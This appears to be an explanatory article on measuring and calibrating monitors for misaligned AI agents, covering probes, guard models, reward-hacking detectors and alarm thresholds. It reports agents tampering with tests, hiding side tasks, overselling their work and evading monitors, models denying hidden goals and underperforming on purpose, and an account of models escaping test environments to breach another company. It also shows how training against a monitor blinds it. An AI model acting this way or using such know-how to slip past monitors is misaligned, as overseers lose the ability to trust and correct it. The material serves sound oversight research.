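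Training the probes helped less here than those figures suggest. Across eight models with hidden goals, one type of probe had a median AUC of 0.908. A method that needed no trained probe had a median of 0.913. It asked each model about its honesty and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". For a model trained to underperform at math, the probe's AUC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the underperformance. The researchers suggest that the model did not believe it had the goal until it saw the example, in which case its earlier denials were not lies.

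### Failures the monitor has never seen

Developers can't collect examples of every failure in advance, so a trained monitor has to recognize new ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this with guard models, classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models were already trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that contained no examples of seven kinds of failure, including extreme sycophancy, scheming, and lying about whether a tool had worked.

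The guard models caught an average of 39% of the unfamiliar failures. Adding detectors that flag any conversation that looks unlike the training data, whether or not it looks unsafe, raised the average to 45%. This was a bigger gain than using a guard model 20 times as large.

Feng and colleagues measured these hit rates at a low false-alarm rate, which they set using familiar kinds of safe conversations. An unfamiliarity detector will tend to flag unfamiliar safe conversations too. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the researchers' example, going from 39% to 45% hits raises d′ from 2.05 to 2.20 on the equal-width model. But if the guard model flagged 1% of safe conversations in real use on its own and 1.5% with the added detectors, d′ would be 2.04 and the whole gain would be a change of threshold. The benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar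 input. Developers can reduce these false alarms by adding such conversations to the training data, which makes them familiar.

Transfer between kinds of reward hacking was uneven in *hacktrace*. A monitor trained without examples of hard-coded answers detected them with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on unseen test tampering was between 0.76 and 0.82. On a different set of coding problems, one version of the monitor had an AUC of 0.92, while the version that had done best in cross-validation on the original problems had an AUC of only 0.63. *hacktrace* reports these results only as AUCs and gives no hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

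In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of a model fine-tuned entirely on reward hacking from those of a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. To test transfer, they applied it to models whose fine-tuning data contained 5% to 90% reward hacking, using a cut-off of 0.5 for every model.

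For Llama, F1 rose from 0.76 at 5% to 0.95 at 50%. But F1 also rises when hacks become more common, and Wilhelm and colleagues did not hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so these scores can't show whether the classifier discriminated better on the second model.

### Hacks that nobody asked for

Most of the *hacktrace* runs come from prompts that encouraged cheating, so the researchers also removed that encouragement and tested the same monitors without retraining them. The agent then cheated in 593 of 3,040 runs when it could edit the tests, about as often as before, and in 37 of 4,000 when it could not.

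The monitors still ranked the runs well, but their false-alarm rates changed. The researchers kept thresholds that had flagged 1% of honest runs in the main test. One activation-based monitor then gave these results:

| Runs without encouragement to cheat | AUC over all runs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could not edit the tests | 0.995 | 73% | 0.1% |
| Agent could edit the tests | 0.984 | 82% | 3.0% |

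The monitor's hit rate is higher on the second set, but its false-alarm rate is 30 times as high there and its AUC is slightly lower. The 73% is also imprecise because it comes from only 37 cheating runs.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied reward hacking that emerged during training. At first, their model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly ever hacked its coding tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, then made it hack often, even though its instructions forbade hacking.

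The researchers had built their monitor before that training. They had another model write examples of hacking, of considering a hack and rejecting it, and of ordinary problem-solving. They ran the examples through the original GPT-OSS-20B and trained the monitor on its activations. They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to the newly trained model's activations, where it identified individual hacking tokens (words or parts of words) with an AUC of 0.995.

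That figure excludes passages that only consider hacking, which are probably the hardest to classify. When whole responses were flagged if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7, the monitor caught every hacked response and raised 14 false alarms in 553 responses. An AI judge had marked hacking-related passages in ten of those 14. The result shows that a monitor can still work after further training of the model it watches, but a single cut-off doesn't show how much better it would do than another monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

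### When the watched model keeps changing

A monitor that reads an agent's activations can stop working when the agent's developer trains the agent further, even if nobody changes the monitor. The new training can lower the scores of all runs together, leaving their order intact but putting most of them below the old cut-off. It can also make misaligned runs look like honest ones. Suppose this happens to the invented monitor, whose cut-off stays where it was when it had 60% hits and 10% false alarms:

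| Effect of training the agent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Flags in 1,000 runs, 50 of them misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 125 |
| All scores fall by 1.5 standard deviations | 11% | 0.3% | 1.53 | 8 |
| Only misaligned runs' scores fall by 1.5 | 11% | 10% | 0.03 | 100 |

The hit rate falls to 11% whether all scores fall or only the misaligned runs' scores do. In the first case, the monitor flags almost nothing, but a lower cut-off would restore its old performance. In the second, it still flags many runs, but those flags are nearly useless and no cut-off would help.

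A developer can't tell which of these has happened from the number of flags. If the agent had stopped misbehaving, the monitor would flag 100 of 1,000 honest runs, the same number as if the monitor had lost its discrimination. Before deciding whether to recalibrate or retrain the monitor, the developer needs to measure its new ROC curve on labeled runs from the updated agent, both honest and misaligned.

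Training an agent to get low scores from its own monitor makes these problems more likely. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that when training penalized the monitor's score directly in the loss, their frozen monitors raised no alarms on whole responses afterward. The monitors still worked when the score only adjusted the agent's reward. The lack of alarms could mean that the agent had stopped hacking, that its scores had all dropped below the cut-off, or that the monitor could no longer distinguish hacks from other responses.

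One *hacktrace* experiment gives clearer evidence of lost discrimination. The researchers penalized the agent whenever the word-frequency classifier found its solution suspicious. After 240 training steps, the classifier's AUC on solutions that passed the visible tests had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 339 of 344 cheating solutions scored below 0.5. The later AUC has a wide 95% interval (0.08 to 0.78) because a few training runs produced most of the cheating. An activation-based monitor not used in the training still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions, so the evidence of cheating had not disappeared.

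Scores can also drift upward. For another *hacktrace* monitor, the researchers asked the agent whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and then read the agent's activations. While they used this monitor as a penalty in training, its average score for honest solutions rose from about 0.16 to 0.30 and then to 0.37. Scores for honest solutions also rose under a heavier penalty, where the AUC was still 0.93 late in training. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drift like this would eventually cause more false alarms, even if the monitor still ranked most runs correctly.

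Running the updated agent's output through a frozen copy of the original agent avoids drift in the activations. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes that many studies of probes in reinforcement learning do this. Scores then change only if the agent's output changes. This method requires an extra pass through a model and loses some evidence. If the updated agent has acquired a hidden goal and denies it, the copy's activations may give no sign that the denial is a lie, because the copy doesn't have that goal.

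## Setting the alarm threshold after training

A developer who has trained a monitor and measured its ROC curve still has to choose where on that curve to run it. The choice depends on how common misaligned runs are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm, and training the monitor changes neither of these.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose the two curves are equally wide, and measure the evidence from the midpoint between them. The honest peak is then at −d′/2 and the misaligned peak at d′/2. For a run with evidence x, the height of the misaligned curve divided by the height of the honest one is:

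e^(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / e^(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = e^(d′x)

Before anyone looks at a run, the odds that it is misaligned are p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. Evidence x multiplies those odds by e^(d′x). Flagging the run is worthwhile if the resulting odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, where the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to pass a misaligned run than to flag it. At the cheapest threshold, c, the two are equal, so:

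e^(d′c) = β, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms gives c = ln(β)/d′.

With a d′ of 1.5, a base rate of 1% and equal costs, β is 99 and c is 4.6/1.5, or 3.06. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, β is 0.99 and c is almost zero. The table shows what happens over 10,000 runs, 100 of them misaligned:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c | Misaligned runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
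|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.06 | 1 | about 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.53 | 22 | 112 | 16% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 78 | 2,263 | 3% |
| 1,000 | −1.54 | 99 | 7,779 | 1% |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for this monitor catches only one misaligned run in 100 and reduces total errors by less than half a percent compared with having no monitor. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best threshold catches 78 in 100. A low hit rate may therefore be the right choice when misbehavior is rare.

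Precision, shown in the last column, falls to 3% in the third row even at the best available threshold, because honest runs outnumber misaligned ones 99 to 1. A team that wanted most of its flags to be correct would have to miss nearly all of the misaligned runs it could otherwise catch.

Few developers know the base rate, or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error in either moves c by about 1.5. The formula is more useful in reverse, for calculating how bad a miss must be to justify a given threshold. For example, a 1% false-alarm rate is optimal for the untrained invented monitor only if a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who thinks a miss is far worse than that should lower the threshold and find more reviewers.

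The best threshold also changes when discrimination improves. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful and 1% of runs are misaligned, raising d′ from 1.5 to 2.12 lowers the best c from 3.06 to 2.17, and the monitor should then catch 13 of every 100 misaligned runs instead of one. A developer who kept the old threshold would lose part of the benefit of training.

At strict thresholds, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the curves. If the invented monitor's misaligned curve is one and a half times as wide as its honest one, the cheapest threshold with equal costs catches about 13% of misaligned runs. With equal widths, it catches about 1%. It is therefore safer to work from the measured ROC curve and choose the point with the lowest value of:

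p × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm

If the monitor reports accurate probabilities, the developer doesn't need curves to set the threshold. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag every run with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being misaligned.

### Twenty more catches for 1,485 more false alarms

The invented monitor looks different on realistic traffic than it did on a balanced test. Here it reviews 10,000 runs with a 1% base rate:

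| Monitor | Misaligned runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| After training that moved the threshold | 80 | 2,475 | 3.1% |
| Untrained, with its threshold lowered to match | 81 | 2,475 | 3.2% |
| After training that improved discrimination | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |

In the second row, each extra catch comes with 74 extra false alarms. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each flag, that is about 12.5 hours of work per extra catch.

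This trade is worthwhile for a review team if a miss is more than 74 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true for an agent that can delete customer data or change its own permissions. It is less likely for an agent whose worst misbehavior is overstating how well it tested code that a person will read anyway. By the formula, the old threshold is ideal when a miss is about 45 times as bad as a false alarm, and the new one is ideal when a miss is about 112 times as bad.

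As the third row shows, the team could have made this trade without training. Before training a monitor, a developer should therefore check the untrained monitor's hit rate at the highest false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle. If that hit rate is good enough, the developer only needs to move the threshold.

The trade also requires someone to check the extra flags. Suppose the team can check only 1,050 flags, the number it received before training. If it now picks 1,050 of the 2,555 flags at random, it will find about 33 misaligned runs, down from 60. Checking the most suspicious runs first would avoid this loss, but a monitor that answers only yes or no can't rank them. Reviewers who see 97 false alarms in every 100 flags may also start dismissing correct flags, as people tend to do when their target is rare.

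### Calibrating to the reviewers' time

Reviewers' time is usually easier to estimate than the cost of a miss, so many developers will start there. If an agent produces 10,000 runs a week and reviewers can deal with about 100 false alarms, the monitor needs a false-alarm rate of 1%. The procedure is then:

1. Collect fresh honest runs from the agent and the kinds of task that the monitor will watch. They should include honest failures and exclude anything used in training.
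2. Score them, and place the cut-off so that 1% of them score above it.
3. Score a second batch of honest runs with that cut-off and count the false alarms.
4. Repeat all of this whenever the monitor, its instructions or the watched agent changes.

A cut-off that looks natural, such as 0.5, is no substitute for this, partly because balanced training data push scores up.

For the first step, ordinary traffic can replace labeled honest runs only if misbehavior is rare. With a 1% base rate, flagging the top 1% of all traffic would give the invented monitor a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% and a hit rate of 19%, compared with 21% for a cut-off set on honest runs alone. The traffic-based cut-off is slightly too high because some of the top-scoring runs are misaligned. Checking those runs by hand and removing the misaligned ones fixes most of the error.

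METR's hidden-side-task tests from January 2026 show how to set the threshold and how imprecise this can be. The monitors gave each run a probability, and METR set the cut-offs using innocent runs, in which the agent did only the main task. It chose a 5% false-alarm rate because a lower rate would have required many more innocent runs.

The resulting cut-offs could be far from 0.5. For one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the cut-off was 0.12, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have required a much higher score to flag a run than METR intended. Even with calibrated cut-offs, monitors missed some side tasks. In one run of that pairing, the agent's side task was to copy a meaningless phrase into a notes file. It did so, searched the file to confirm the phrase was there, and then wrote it again. METR thinks a person would probably have found this suspicious, but GPT-5 gave the run a score of only 0.03.

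Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six score above a 5% cut-off, so a few unusual runs can move the cut-off a long way. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, which for the invented monitor would mean a hit rate anywhere from 30% to 60%. METR found the same problem in its own results. Its 95% intervals for the share of runs in which the agent got away with the side task were at most about ten percentage points wide when it held the cut-offs fixed, but the widest were about 50 points when it allowed for uncertainty in the cut-offs.

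METR gave a score of 0 to runs that were too long for a monitor to read. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fewer than 4% for most other monitors. No useful threshold can catch misbehavior in a run with a score of 0, so in live use, a developer should split long runs into parts or send unreadable ones to another reviewer.

### Checking a 1% false-alarm rate

The third step needs new runs because the developer chose the cut-off to make the false-alarm rate close to 1% on the first batch. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n new honest runs would be 0.99ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5% at 299 runs, so about 300 honest runs with no false alarms are enough to show, at the 95% confidence level, that the rate is below 1%.

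Such a small check is very hard to pass, however. A monitor with a true rate of 0.5%, twice as good as required, would have at least one false alarm in 300 runs 78% of the time. Larger checks can tolerate some false alarms:

| Honest runs in the check | Most false alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 630 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,050 | 5 | 57% |
| 1,700 | 10 | 76% |

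A monitor whose actual false-alarm rate is exactly 1% will almost always fail these checks, whatever their size, so a developer who wants to show that the rate is below 1% has to aim for a lower rate. Just estimating a rate of about 1% takes roughly 1,500 honest runs for a 95% interval of ±0.5 percentage points, and about 9,500 for ±0.2.

These numbers assume independent runs. A thousand attempts at the same ten tasks provide much less information than attempts at a thousand different tasks. The runs also have to resemble current traffic. Changing the prompts tripled the false-alarm rate of one *hacktrace* monitor.

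Once the monitor is in use, reviewers' decisions can be used to update the estimate of its false-alarm rate. If they reject 990 flags in a week of 10,000 runs and misbehavior is rare, the false-alarm rate must be about 10%, and nobody needs to label the runs that the monitor passed. The weekly number of flags is also a warning sign that is easy to track. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the untrained monitor in the invented example would raise about 120 flags in 10,000 runs. Chance alone would rarely take this below 98 or above 142, so a count outside that range is a reason to recalibrate.

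Neither check measures the hit rate, so after each change the developer also has to test the monitor on runs known to be misaligned.

### Alarms on customers' agents

OpenAI now monitors agents that its customers run. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did, and OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

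The review happens while the agent works, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the alarm goes off. An alarm raised after the agent has deleted a database can prevent further damage, but it can't undo the deletion. The formula weights a miss by the damage that a flag would have prevented, so late alarms justify a stricter threshold than early ones.

The harm from a false alarm varies too. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that a user of its Astra models can sometimes read the findings, decide that the agent acted properly, and let a paused chat continue. On mobile devices and for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep, the company can't give a detailed explanation and the chat is over. Software that connects directly to the models can't resume a stopped conversation either. A false alarm might delay the first user by a few minutes and lose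 the others hours of an agent's work, so one threshold is unlikely to be ideal for both.

Users' decisions to continue would be unreliable labels for false alarms, since a user in a hurry may continue without reading the findings. These labels would also cover only the conversations that the monitor stopped.

### Alarms inside OpenAI

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI then changed its handling of alarms in its own research. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

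Under this rule, doubtful cases count as real, which makes sense if a miss could be disastrous. But it also means that false alarms require urgent checking. If the rule covered 10,000 runs a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 99 false pages and up to 50 hours of urgent checking every day. Keeping false pages to about two a day would require a rate of 0.02%. At that rate, the invented monitor would catch only 2% of misaligned runs before training, and 8% after training that improved its discrimination. Verifying that the rate is this low would take about 15,000 honest runs with no false alarms.

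Using several monitors in sequence makes low false-alarm rates easier to reach. Suppose a monitor with the invented monitor's d′ of 1.53 uses a loose threshold that gives 94% hits and 50% false alarms. It passes the runs it flags to a second monitor with 60% hits and 10% false alarms. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 56% of misaligned runs with 5% false alarms, while a single monitor would catch 46% at the same false-alarm rate. Errors are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller. The developer should calibrate the final alarm on the whole sequence, because the second monitor sees only runs that already look suspicious.

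OpenAI tests its layered system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people or models try to defeat the system. Hits can be measured on the recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but false alarms have to be measured on ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations involved in the July incident. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. During the investigation, OpenAI also used hindsight to raise its monitor's recall on the kinds of behavior it had found. Its account gives no false-alarm rates, so these gains could come from better discrimination or from a lower threshold. A monitor tuned on a known incident will also usually perform better on that incident than on the next one.

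OpenAI is working toward tiered responses, with fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Each tier needs its own threshold because false alarms are more disruptive when the response is stronger. Saving a run for someone to sample later takes almost no effort, a page interrupts an engineer, and a mistaken shutdown may halt a large training run.

### Flag rates in real coding sessions

Zhang provides the flag rates for the 8,600 coding sessions mentioned at the start. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from internal work at Transluce, the research organization behind the study. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, checked them for overselling, where the agent presents its work as better or more thoroughly checked than it is, and for monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review or test without permission.

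| Sessions | Behavior | Flagged | Flagged as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

These rates come from a review of past sessions, not from live alarms. At these rates, a team that investigated every case of overselling in SWE-chat would have about 19 times as many cases to investigate as a team that looked only at the severe ones.

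Zhang and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold for severe cases, telling the judge to treat anything uncertain as not severe. While refining its instructions, they checked the severe flags by hand and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each one. These checks should reduce false alarms, but they reveal few misses because they mostly cover runs that the judge had already flagged. The researchers did not publish the share of flags that these checks confirmed, so the table shows how often the judge flagged sessions, not how often agents misbehaved.

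A low flag rate does limit the false-alarm rate, however, because every false alarm is a flag. The judge flagged at most one of 3,671 Transluce sessions as severe monitor evasion, so its false-alarm rate for that verdict on that traffic is almost certainly below 0.2%. This limit may not apply to SWE-chat, where the work and users were different. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions contained explicit rules for code review, accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion.

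If the severe overselling rates are roughly right, the base rate is about 20 times as high in SWE-chat as at Transluce. For a monitor with a d′ of 1.5, the optimal criterion would be about 2.0 lower in SWE-chat if the relative harm of misses and false alarms is the same in both places. A threshold calibrated for one team's agents could therefore be badly wrong for another's, even if the monitor discriminates equally well for both.
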